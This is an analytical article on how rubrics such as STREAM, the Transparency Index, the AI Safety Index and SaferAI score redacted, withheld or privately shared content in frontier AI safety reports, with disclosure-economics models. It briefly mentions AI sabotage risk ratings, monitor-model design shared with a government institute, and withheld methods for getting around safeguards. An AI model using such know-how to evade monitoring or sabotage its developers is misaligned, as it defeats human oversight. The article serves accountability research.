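# Scoring withheld, redacted and privately shared content in frontier model safety reports

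## What do frontier model safety reports leave unpublished?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers usually publish a report on safety testing when they release one, and outside researchers grade these reports for completeness. Developers leave some tests unmentioned, black out some passages and send some results only to a government body, so graders have to decide how to score each of these gaps.

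### The documents and their graders

The basic document is the model report, which many developers call a system card or model card. In it, a developer describes a new model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. It includes the model's score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Human experts had averaged 0.221 on the test.

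These documents can change after release, so a grade applies to a specific dated version. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later added a fuller account of what its alignment tests could not establish.

A risk report is a periodic document, not tied to a single release, in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose overall. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers all of the company's models, including those used only by its own staff. In it, Anthropic weighs the models' capabilities against its security controls and safeguards, then rates each danger. It rated the risk of sabotage by an AI model "very low but not negligible". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to such reports, written first for developers' safety teams and then for regulators and auditors,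 since laws in California, New York and the EU now bear on internal use. Outside scientists also read both kinds of document, partly to find mistakes in the testing.

Graders work from a rubric, a list of criteria with rules for awarding points. Two common rubrics are STREAM, for chemical and biological tests, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, graders ask how the developer acquired its training data and quote the passage that earned the point. A report's completeness score is the share of the rubric's criteria that it satisfies. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only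 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions.

Those numbers describe the write-up and don't show whether o3 was safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) states that a developer can meet its standard with a badly flawed test, as long as the developer publishes enough for outsiders to spot the flaws. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high completeness score as proof that the testing was good.

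A weak report can also reach a correct conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded the reviewers. A grader who scores reporting should mark down a report with inadequate evidence even if its conclusion is correct.

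### How content goes missing

An invented example makes the different kinds of gap easier to see. Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 questions about failed laboratory experiments. With nothing held back, the entry in its model report has three parts:

- The score: 68%, averaged over ten runs, against 54% for practising virologists.
- A sample question: "A cell culture dies two days after a technician changes its growth medium. Name the two likeliest causes and a test that would tell them apart."
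- The prompting: the developer used a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions, gave it web search and told it to reason before answering.

The developer could fall short of that entry in several ways.

| Form of missing content | What the developer prints | What an outsider cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The 68% score, with no sample question and no word on prompting | Whether the developer forgot, saw no need or had something to hide |
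| Statement that it did not run the test | "We did not run the laboratory test on this model." | What the score would have been |
| Summary without its evidence | "Biology testing raised no serious concern." | Which tests, which scores, and how close they came to a worrying level |
| Marked redaction | "A culture of [REDACTED] dies two days after a technician [REDACTED]. Name the two likeliest causes." | What the missing words are, and whether they had to go |
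| Private disclosure, as an unconfirmed claim | "We gave the question and the prompts to a government institute." | Whether the institute received them, or read them |
| Private disclosure, with an attestation | The same sentence, plus the institute's own statement: "We read all 50 questions and the prompts. The test is easier than its title suggests." | The content itself |

Silence, where the developer neither addresses a criterion nor acknowledges leaving it out, is common. Reed and colleagues found no sample question and no full account of prompting in any of the three reports they read, even though those were among the most detailed of their time. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. Reed and colleagues point out that without an example, a reader can't tell whether the questions call for recalling facts or for planning.

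Details such as the answer format sometimes determine what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which each question had the model pick a single right answer. Those scores suggest no progress. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later had both models pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If OpenAI hadn't published the answer format, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect that the easier format was hiding a difference between the models.

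Stating that a test was not run is more useful to readers than silence, provided the statement is about the model in the report. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic warns that it may skip uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task, for models that do not push the frontier. It says the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The policy is sensible, but it covers models in general, and readers still need to know whether Anthropic ran a trial for this one.

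METR was bothered that the report gives a summary without the evidence behind it. The section METR reviewed takes up about five of the report's roughly 100 pages, while sabotage takes up 45.

In a marked redaction, the developer removes content but shows where it was, with or without giving a reason. The barest example is in the contents list of Anthropic's February report, where one entry reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what the appendix covered. A made-up biology question from McCaslin and colleagues shows how much more a developer can keep. They blank out the pathogen and the genetic change but keep the structure of the task, give the approximate length of each removed passage (600 words for four protocol steps), and place the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can judge what skill the question tests without learning how to do anything dangerous.

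A redaction is material if the hidden content could change a careful reader's view of the report's conclusions. Redacting the experts' 54% in the invented test would be material, because the 68% means little without it. A contractor's name would rarely be material.

Private disclosure means giving content to a chosen recipient but not to the public. The recipient may be an outside evaluator such as METR, or a government AI safety institute that tests advanced models, like Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If only the developer says the handover happened, the claim is unconfirmed. An attestation is a public statement by an independent party that it saw specific withheld content, and what it concluded. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* comes close to a model attestation. The reviewers state that they read five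 passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, and they try to flag each place where nonpublic evidence shaped their conclusions.

Developers can also truthfully claim private disclosure after sharing very different amounts of material. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what developers might give outside evaluators into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. For safety measures, the minimal level includes a bare list of what the developer has put in place. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator gets full internal test reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

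### The reasons developers give

In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacts text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Developers across the industry give other reasons too, and outsiders have a much better chance of checking some reasons than others.

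Public safety is the most important reason for withholding content. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as a missing step in making a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues give the examples of detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Only a specialist who has read the withheld text can check a claim that it is hazardous, so the general public can't.

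Security is a separate concern, because published details could help someone attack the developer or its safeguards. Delaney and colleagues note that a description of a company's defences against its own staff could help a malicious insider get around them, and they would put that material in a confidential annex for regulators. Someone with the right expertise has to review this material too.

Trade secrecy is probably the hardest reason for withholding content to test, because only the developer knows what a rival would gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risk, allows redactions that protect training methods and the organisations the company works with. A grader can partly check such claims by looking at what competitors publish. In spring 2025, Google published confidence intervals for its virology result but no human baseline,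 while OpenAI and Anthropic published human baselines without confidence intervals. Any of the three would find it difficult to argue that such figures are trade secrets.

Legal duty covers classified information and confidentiality agreements. Readers can look up a statute, but they can't see a private contract. Privacy applies to people who appear in transcripts or took part in tests. A developer can often protect them by removing names, so leaving out a whole section on privacy grounds needs some explanation.

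Test contamination is the easiest reason to check. If the questions reach the open web, later models may train on them and score well from memory. This justifies keeping the question set private, but not withholding the score, the number of questions or, in most cases, the prompting method. It is also a weak reason to withhold a sample question. Reed and colleagues argue that a developer can publish a single example and still keep many of the benefits of a private test.

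Few of these reasons constrain a developer much unless it commits in advance to what each one covers, because it can otherwise see a result and then choose a reason to withhold it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to publish results "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. The paper calls for more detailed redaction criteria, set beforehand, to limit the company's discretion.

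### One blank, several explanations

In the invented test, the developer might print only "[Biology results removed for public safety.]" The model may have scored 68%, with a real hazard in the write-up. It may have scored 91%, far above the virologists, which would make the release look reckless. Or the team may have run out of time and have no score. A grader can't tell which from the printed line. Always deducting points for it would punish a developer with a genuine hazard and give it a motive to publish, but never deducting them would reward developers for hiding a reckless release or a test they didn't finish.

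The less innocent explanations are plausible. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and they describe AI developers testing models under intense time pressure. A grader therefore can't assume that a redaction protects hazardous information, though neither point shows that any AI company has used one to hide a bad result or a skipped test. Publishing everything wouldn't solve the problem, because more detail brings more risk of exposing vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes this risk in evaluators' public reports, and also that redactions can remove what readers need to scrutinise a conclusion.

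The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an actual example of such a redaction, in the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company redacted one incident in full. It had given its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and asked whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything, and it published the model's review. According to that review, the incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. The review gives readers some reason to think the redaction is material, but it comes from the company's own AI system, and readers still don't know what happened.

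Visible redactions at least show readers where material is missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was moderately reassured by the same document, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot check that presumption from the published text.

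## How do existing rubrics score missing content?

A developer that redacts a passage can get full marks for it under one rubric and none under another. Four current rubrics differ in how they score missing content, partly because they grade different things.

STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, has the narrowest scope. McCaslin and colleagues wrote version 1 in August 2025 for individual tests described in a single model report. It has 28 criteria, but they never all apply to the same test because some are alternatives, such as those for tests with and without a human baseline. For a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, 20 apply.

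*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of their wider practices, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. It counts only public information.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) mostly assesses companies' conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades.

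SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, grades developers' safety policies rather than their reports. Its December 2025 ratings cover frameworks, which set out how developers promise to test models and manage danger and so have no test results to leave out.

| Question | STREAM | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does silence score? | 0, if the grader can tell that the criterion applied | No point | No set mark; reviewers decide | No credit for a promise the framework lacks |
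| Does a stated "we did not do this" earn credit? | Yes, where the criterion asks whether the developer did something | Probably, going by the 2024 results | No set credit | Does not arise, since SaferAI grades promises |
| Does a reason for withholding earn credit? | Rarely on its own | No, the content has to be public | No set credit | No set credit; SaferAI calls for redaction criteria set in advance |
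| Does private disclosure earn credit? | Yes, up to full marks | No | Possibly, as evidence for reviewers | A promise of it earned partial credit |
| Who must confirm it? | The recipient, with an exception for ways around safeguards | Nobody, since readers can check the published text | Nobody | Nobody, since the sharing has yet to happen |

### What silence costs

A STREAM grader scores a report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. Each criterion has a short list of minimum details and a list of further ones. A report with all the minimum details gets 0.5, and one that also has all or most of the further details gets 1. McCaslin and colleagues included the half mark to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. They think a report must satisfy every criterion to give outsiders enough to scrutinise.

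The invented virology test shows how strict this is. Even with nothing held back, the developer's entry gets 0 for statistical uncertainty because it gives no confidence interval or similar measure, which is the minimum. The number of runs can't earn the half mark because it is on the full-credit list. The sample question also gets 0, because the minimum is a question with a sample answer. The developer in this example lost these points because it didn't know what the rubric required.

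STREAM also requires content to appear in the model report itself. If the designers of a test published human scores in their own paper but the developer leaves them out of its model report, the grader treats them as missing. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one document so that nothing important is overlooked. As a result, a grader can mark information as missing even when it is easy to find elsewhere.

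Under STREAM, a report can leave out some information without losing points, because several requirements apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a developer should say how far the model's refusals affected its score, but only if they did. When a report doesn't mention refusals, a grader can't tell whether there were none or the developer ignored them. McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders will often be unable to spot this kind of failure, so it may not affect the report's score.

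STREAM has a larger gap because it scores each reported test separately. If a developer runs five biology tests and describes only three, the other two have no row on the score sheet. One criterion covers any other important evidence behind the developer's conclusion about risk, but a grader would have to know that the tests existed to notice they were missing. STREAM therefore measures how fully a developer describes the tests it chose to report, and isn't much use for detecting tests the developer withheld.

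A company earns no point in the Transparency Index for information it does not disclose, but it has usually been asked for that information directly. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit transparency reports on their practices. Of the 13 companies in the final index, seven prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers used AI agents to search for information and checked each item by hand.

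The meaning of a blank therefore depends on who prepared the report. A company that wrote its own report had seen every indicator, so a missing answer is hard to attribute to oversight. If the researchers searched for the information, a blank may also mean that they missed something. The index gives no point in either case, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that scores depend a good deal on a company's effort.

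Earlier disclosures don't make up for information missing from later ones either. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index treats this as a step backwards.

The AI Safety Index has no fixed penalty for missing content. The institute's staff fill in a grading sheet for each domain, such as risk assessment or governance, and write "Not Mentioned" where they found nothing. Reviewers then give each company one grade for the whole domain. They have a short description of each letter grade but no fixed weights for the indicators, and the published grading method has no instruction for handling "Not Mentioned" entries. In risk assessment, an F means "no credible assessment" and uncontrolled serious harm. Reviewers have to decide for themselves whether to treat an assessment that a company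 never mentioned as no assessment.

In practice, companies with the same entry got very different grades. OpenAI's entry for tests of manipulation was "Not Mentioned", yet OpenAI got the highest grade in the risk assessment domain, a C+. xAI's entry for tests of automated AI research was also "Not Mentioned", and one reviewer listed it among the "gaping holes" in the company's assessment. xAI got a D-. The comparison shows that nobody can work out how either entry affected the company's grade, but it doesn't show that reviewers were unfair, because xAI also had much weaker evidence elsewhere.

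Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell which interpretation had more effect on the final grade.

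Missing information can end up reported as a negative finding. For human uplift trials, the grading sheets have "Not Mentioned" for eight of the nine companies. Only Anthropic's entry records that the company's model evaluations did not include such a trial. Yet the index's results section includes the unqualified statement that no company conducts uplift trials for the models the index covers. That may well be true, but for most of the companies it is inferred only from the lack of any mention.

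### When "we did not do this" earns credit

STREAM can give a developer as much credit for disclosing that it didn't do a check as for reporting the result of one. One criterion covers whether a developer repeated a test under different conditions, such as with other safeguards or tools. A developer that didn't can get half a mark for saying so and a full mark for explaining why. Similarly, a developer that never compared its automated grading model with a human expert can still get full credit if it admits this and gives a brief explanation.

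A developer must do more to justify a missing human baseline. It gets half a mark for a brief reason, such as cost or legal limits, and a full mark for adding details, such as a rough estimate of that cost. It must also offer another way to interpret the score, such as the results of earlier models. Without this requirement, a developer could explain why it had no baseline but leave readers unable to interpret a score of 68%.

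These rules follow from McCaslin and colleagues' decision to grade only reporting and to avoid giving safety teams much more work than a rigorous test already involves. But the allowance applies only to criteria about whether a developer did something. For other criteria, a candid statement such as "We did not calculate a confidence interval" still scores 0.

STREAM's main text and its appendix checklist also set different conditions for full credit on the same criterion. In the main text, a developer that ran no extra tests gets full credit for explaining why. In the checklist, full credit depends instead on whether the developer confirms that it reported the most worrying score it obtained and says whether it checked for test questions in the training data. Two careful graders could therefore give different marks to the same developer's report that it ran no extra tests, depending on which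 version they used.

The best evidence for the Transparency Index comes from its 2024 edition, in which scores rose largely because companies published new information in their reports. One of the main areas of new disclosure was the use of human labour to create training data. Wan and colleagues report that several companies clarified that they used none. This suggests that a disclosed "no" can earn the point, which would make sense for a measure of transparency, since readers learn something from either answer.

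The AI Safety Index gave an F in risk assessment both to a company that reported no outside testing and to three that had not publicly mentioned any. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent outside testing of its model before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the grading sheet's entry for such testing is "No public mention".

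Z.ai's candour may have helped its score even though all four companies got an F, since the grade covers six indicators and all four had little to show on the others. Reviewers might have given Z.ai a slightly higher mark that still rounded to an F. But an admission such as "we did no outside testing" is awkward for an index that grades conduct, because it makes the company more transparent while confirming that its testing was poor. If Z.ai was rewarded for its candour, it was probably in the information-sharing domain, where answering the institute's survey is itself an indicator.

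### Hazardous and secret details

STREAM has the most detailed rules for content that a developer thinks it shouldn't publish. A developer isn't marked down for leaving sensitive information out of its model report if it states in the report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides an attestation relevant to the information. McCaslin and colleagues want the attestation printed in the report.

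The word "specific" matters because a general statement like "We shared our biology results with the government" wouldn't excuse a missing account of the prompting. Readers can't tell from it whether the developer shared the prompts.

"Sensitive" information here includes proprietary methods, information that could threaten national security, and anything else that would be inappropriate to publish. Developers can use the rule even for criteria that STREAM doesn't flag as hazardous, as long as they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest. Most graders couldn't judge whether a detail is truly dangerous, and they don't have to, because the rule relies on the outside party having seen it.

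For some kinds of content, STREAM sets different conditions:

- **Sample questions.** A developer may black out major parts of a question and its answer without involving an outside party, provided the remaining text shows how complex the task is. To get full credit, it must also say whether the question is typical of the test.
- **Ways around safeguards.** A developer may omit details that would help attackers defeat a model's protections if it shares them with at least one third party. The note that allows this doesn't mention an attestation.
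- **Elicitation.** This is the work testers do to bring out a model's full abilities, through prompts, tools and extra training. The developer must publish everything that isn't sensitive. If only sensitive details could prove that the testers tried hard enough, a third party should attest to the rigour of their work.

The elicitation rule is the most demanding because the outsider has to judge the work, not just acknowledge receiving a file. The safeguards rule is the weakest. A developer could write that it had shared its jailbreaking methods with an unnamed third party, and a grader who followed that rule alone would have no reason to ask for more, even though a half-hearted attempt to get around a safeguard can make a dangerous model look safe. The general rule would close this gap if graders applied it here too, but the text doesn't specify whether they should.

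McCaslin and colleagues also include example answers for developers to imitate. In one invented answer, the developer lists "Unreported internal testing" as important evidence for its conclusion about risk. It says that it assessed 12 chemical and biological threat scenarios, can't give details because of information hazards, and found no need to raise the model to "Elevated Concern".

The passage is better than no disclosure, because readers learn that the tests exist, how many scenarios they covered and how much weight the developer put on them. A companion passage adds a threshold, under which a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios would count towards the higher risk level. But readers don't learn how many scenarios showed such an increase. It could be none or three, and three would be much weaker grounds for release.

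The example also has little outside confirmation. The developer in it says that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and agreed with its risk rating, partly on the basis of the internal tests. But the example includes no statement from the experts themselves, so it doesn't meet STREAM's own general rule for withheld details. The fill-in template that McCaslin and colleagues provide for developers has no space for an attestation either. A developer that copied the example and the template in good faith could easily miss the most important safeguard in the standard.

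Rubrics can also handle secrecy by leaving questions out. McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed criteria after biosecurity experts and people familiar with testing at AI companies flagged them as potentially sensitive. The Future of Life Institute does not grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. Dropping a question avoids penalizing companies for justified secrecy, but the grade then doesn't reflect a practice that may matter a great deal.

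The AI Safety Index's grading scales for risk assessment and information sharing, the two most relevant to reporting, make no exception for hazardous content. On the information-sharing scale, an F describes a company that "withholds or distorts safety information". Read literally, that would cover a developer that withheld the recipe for a pathogen. An expert reviewer would presumably treat that case differently, but the scale leaves this to the reviewer's judgment.

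The institute is also wary of hazard claims, noting in its explanation of why independent review matters that companies may cite them to limit transparency. It collects information on whether outside reviewers' findings are published unredacted, which favours full publication even in biosecurity.

### Credit for telling someone else

The Transparency Index gives private disclosure no credit until the content becomes public, but it offers companies an easy way to publish. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers relied on what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which the companies used to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A company that had told only its customers how much computing power it used could earn the point by putting the figure in its report.

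The AI Safety Index also surveys companies directly, with 34 questions on matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing. The Future of Life Institute tells companies not to share confidential information and publishes their answers in full. Companies may skip questions, and five of the nine took part.

A company can publicly answer questions about a document it keeps private. Meta told the institute that its full whistleblowing policy is private but summarised in its public code of conduct, and then answered questions about what the policy covers. The institute later called the quality scores for Meta's policy "reasonable", though it also criticised the company for suppressing dissent.

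In its answers, OpenAI said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early versions of its safeguards, along with unpublished material such as the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of its monitor models. The Future of Life Institute put this on the grading sheet, where reviewers could count it in OpenAI's favour. Under STREAM's general rule, sharing this material could make up for missing content only if the UK AI Security Institute provided a statement.

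The AI Safety Index requires no such statement. The institute says it can't independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Its reviewers can discount claims they find implausible, but a plausible-sounding false claim of private disclosure would look the same on the sheet as a true one.

SaferAI's ratings give credit at an even earlier stage. One company earned partial credit for committing to share results with "relevant stakeholders." Less than full credit seems right, because the company hadn't said who would receive the results. "Relevant stakeholders" could mean a government institute with biosecurity experts, or investors and large customers. The company could keep its promise without giving the results to anyone able to find a flaw in them.

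SaferAI also gives credit for the promise to share information, whether or not the company keeps it. To find out whether the company shared anything, a reader has to look at a model report or ask the recipient. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its own safety frameworks domain but leaves the scoring to its reviewers, so they could score the same vague promise differently from SaferAI.

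### Where the rules conflict

Suppose the developer of the virology test decides that its prompts are too sensitive to print. It reports only that it gave them to a government institute, and the institute says nothing. A STREAM grader should give 0 for elicitation, because the report lacks the minimum details and no attestation makes up for the gap. The Transparency Index would give no credit for sharing the prompts with the institute, while a reviewer for the AI Safety Index might credit it as a sign of outside scrutiny. SaferAI's graders would have nothing to score unless the company had promised in its framework to share the prompts.

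If the institute then publishes a statement that it read the prompts and found the testing rigorous, the STREAM score can rise from 0 to 1. The Transparency Index still awards no points. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index may be more impressed, but no rule requires a higher score.

The rubrics differ most on who needs to see the evidence. STREAM keeps dangerous details out of public view by letting a qualified outsider read them on the public's behalf. The Transparency Index aims to preserve readers' ability to check the evidence themselves. An outsider's attestation can't replace that, because readers would have to trust one more institution.

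The Transparency Index rarely raises this conflict for hazardous content, because few of its indicators call for anything that would help someone build a weapon. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Those are mainly commercial secrets, so strictly requiring companies to publish them carries little risk to public safety. The same requirement could do real damage if applied to the chemical and biological tests that STREAM covers.

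The two instruments do differ on trade secrets. STREAM's definition of sensitive information includes proprietary methods, so a developer could withhold a valuable prompting technique, obtain an attestation and keep full marks. The Transparency Index would give no credit for a commercial secret handled in the same way. Wan and colleagues leave it to research to establish when transparency genuinely conflicts with other values, and their index makes no allowance for such conflicts in the meantime.

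There is also a trade-off between consistency and judgement. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports with a near-final draft of STREAM, then clarified the wording so that different graders would usually agree. That protects developers from arbitrary marks, but a STREAM grader must score each criterion separately and can't take off extra marks because all the blanks concern a model's most dangerous abilities. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index can lower a grade for that reason, although the company may never find out which blank lowered it.

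SaferAI's approach makes it possible to hold a developer to rules it set before seeing its results, which the other rubrics mostly don't. Its weakness is that it gives credit for promises, which are easy to make. A company could earn partial credit for saying that it will inform "relevant stakeholders", keep its word by briefing a few investors, and then get 0 under STREAM for the report in which it says it did so.

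## What can a grader infer from silence?

Most rubrics give a developer no points when its report is silent on an item. Whether that is fair depends on why the developer is silent, which a grader usually can't find out. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, mostly in markets where sellers know more about a product than their customers do. They found that under certain conditions, customers should assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't disclose. Safety reports meet some of those conditions but clearly not others.

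### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have done better by saying "at least three". By the same logic, a buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, so the seller's best move is to give the exact number.

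The same argument applies to safety tests. Suppose many developers run a test that scores their models from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring), with every score equally likely. Each developer wants outsiders to think well of its model. Outsiders can't tell silent developers apart, so they judge each one by the silent group's average score.

1. If nobody publishes, outsiders put every model at 0.5. Developers with results above 0.5 can do better by publishing, so they do.
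2. The silent developers now range from 0 to 0.5, and outsiders put them at 0.25. Those above 0.25 publish.
3. The average of the remaining group drops to 0.125, and developers above that publish too.

Each round halves the silent group, until only a developer with a result of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling. Outsiders who understand it will assume from the start that a silent developer's result is 0.

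Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any. If the buyer thinks through the salesman's motives, the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase.

This doesn't seem to work for safety reports, where gaps are common. If it did, a ban on lying would be enough and graders would have little to do, because readers would assume the worst about any gap and developers would hurry to fill it. It's also hard to believe that all three developers in Reed and colleagues' study left out a sample question because theirs was the worst possible.

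### Where safety reports break the assumptions

Grossman assumes that sellers can't lie about, for example, how many apples they are selling, because the buyer can count them afterwards. Outsiders can rerun some safety tests on a released model, but not those that needed an internal version without refusals. Inventing a score would still be risky, because the staff and contractors who ran the test know the real one. Vague claims are a bigger problem. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is undefined. Nobody can check "Biology testing raised no serious concern" either, because "serious" is undefined, so a grader should probably treat it as close to silence.

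Grossman also assumes that disclosure is free. Adding a score to a report takes almost no effort, but a full account of a test takes staff time and may help competitors or expose hazardous details.

The buyer in the apple example knows that the seller has counted the apples, but readers of a safety report often don't know whether the developer ran a given test. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of the idea that buyers can check reports. Readers of a safety report can't verify such a statement, because nobody outside an AI company has a list of every test it ran.

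Readers of a safety report may disagree about whether a high score is good. A high virology score that worries a biosecurity expert may impress a drug company looking for a capable research assistant. A developer could therefore leave out a high score to avoid criticism, or a low one to avoid looking behind its rivals. A missing safeguard failure rate is easier to interpret, because a high rate looks bad to all of them.

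Some developers may also be silent because they have never heard of the criterion, though this excuse gets weaker the longer a rubric has been public.

### When publishing has a cost

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. Suppose the results are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1. A developer that publishes a 0.7 then ends up with 0.6.

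Call the threshold *t*: developers with results below *t* stay silent and those above it publish. The silent results run evenly from 0 to *t*, so outsiders put a silent developer at *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

*t* − 0.1 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 0.2.

A developer with a result of 0.3 gets 0.2 by publishing and 0.1 by staying silent, so it publishes. One with 0.15 would get only 0.05 by publishing, so it stays silent. A fifth of developers stay silent, and their average result is 0.1.

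An outsider who treats silence as a 0 therefore slightly underrates most silent developers. Silence still indicates a poor result, because every silent developer is in the bottom fifth. The threshold is always twice the cost, so silence reveals less as the cost rises. At a cost of 0.3, 60% of developers stay silent, and some of them have above-average results. At 0.5, nobody publishes, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

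A completeness score gives the same point whatever the result was, so it acts as a small reward for publishing. If developers value that point at 0.05, the net disincentive to publish halves and the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If they value it at 0.1, every developer publishes. Scoring silence as zero is therefore effective when the deterrent is modest, such as staff time. It puts just as much pressure on a developer for whom publishing would create a real hazard, so graders need a separate rule for that case.

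### When some developers have no result

Restaurants in England can choose whether to display their official hygiene rating. In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth cite a 2019 survey of how people in the UK interpret a missing rating sticker. 62% associated it with poor hygiene, 17% thought the business hadn't been inspected, and 9% thought it hadn't put the sticker up yet. All of these guesses are sensible, and some restaurants with bad ratings presumably benefit from the uncertainty.

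Ronald Dye worked out the consequences in 1985. Suppose that publishing is free again, but a quarter of developers have no result to report and can't prove it, and their models are no better or worse than anyone else's. Developers with poor results can then stay silent and be mistaken for developers who have no result.

The silent group has two parts. A quarter of all developers have no result, and outsiders would put their models at 0.5 on average. The other three quarters have results, of which a share *t* fall below the threshold, with an average of *t*/2. Outsiders put a silent developer at the average of the whole group, and a developer at the threshold is indifferent when that average equals its own result:

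(¼ × ½ + ¾*t* × *t*/2) ÷ (¼ + ¾*t*) = *t*

Multiplying out gives 3*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and the only positive solution is *t* = 1/3.

Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result and 25 have a result below one third. These 50 stay silent and the other 50 publish. Outsiders who score silence as 0 are much too harsh, because the fair estimate for a silent developer is one third and half of the silent developers have no result to hide.

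The same calculation works for any share *q* of developers without a result, not just a quarter. The threshold becomes √*q*/(1 + √*q*), and the share of silent developers who have no result is √*q*. A few developers without results can let many more hide bad ones. If 1% have no result, 10% of all developers stay silent, and nine out of ten of those are withholding a bad result. If 81% have no result, nine out of ten silent developers have nothing to hide.

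A grader should consider how often developers don't run the test in question. Any developer can run a public multiple-choice benchmark in an afternoon, so silence about one is suspicious. Silence about a human uplift trial, which needs participants and months of work, more likely means that the developer never ran it. These are judgements about likelihood, and the exact figures assume that results are evenly spread and that outsiders reason correctly.

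Dye's model also assumes that developers lack results by chance, which is generous to AI companies because they decide which tests to run and may skip the ones they expect to go badly. If untested models would have averaged 0.3 instead of 0.5, the threshold would drop from 0.33 to about 0.22, because silence would look worse and fewer developers with results would choose it.

### How people read silence in experiments

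All these calculations assume that readers are properly suspicious. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or leaves a blank. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it, and receivers should treat a blank as a 1.

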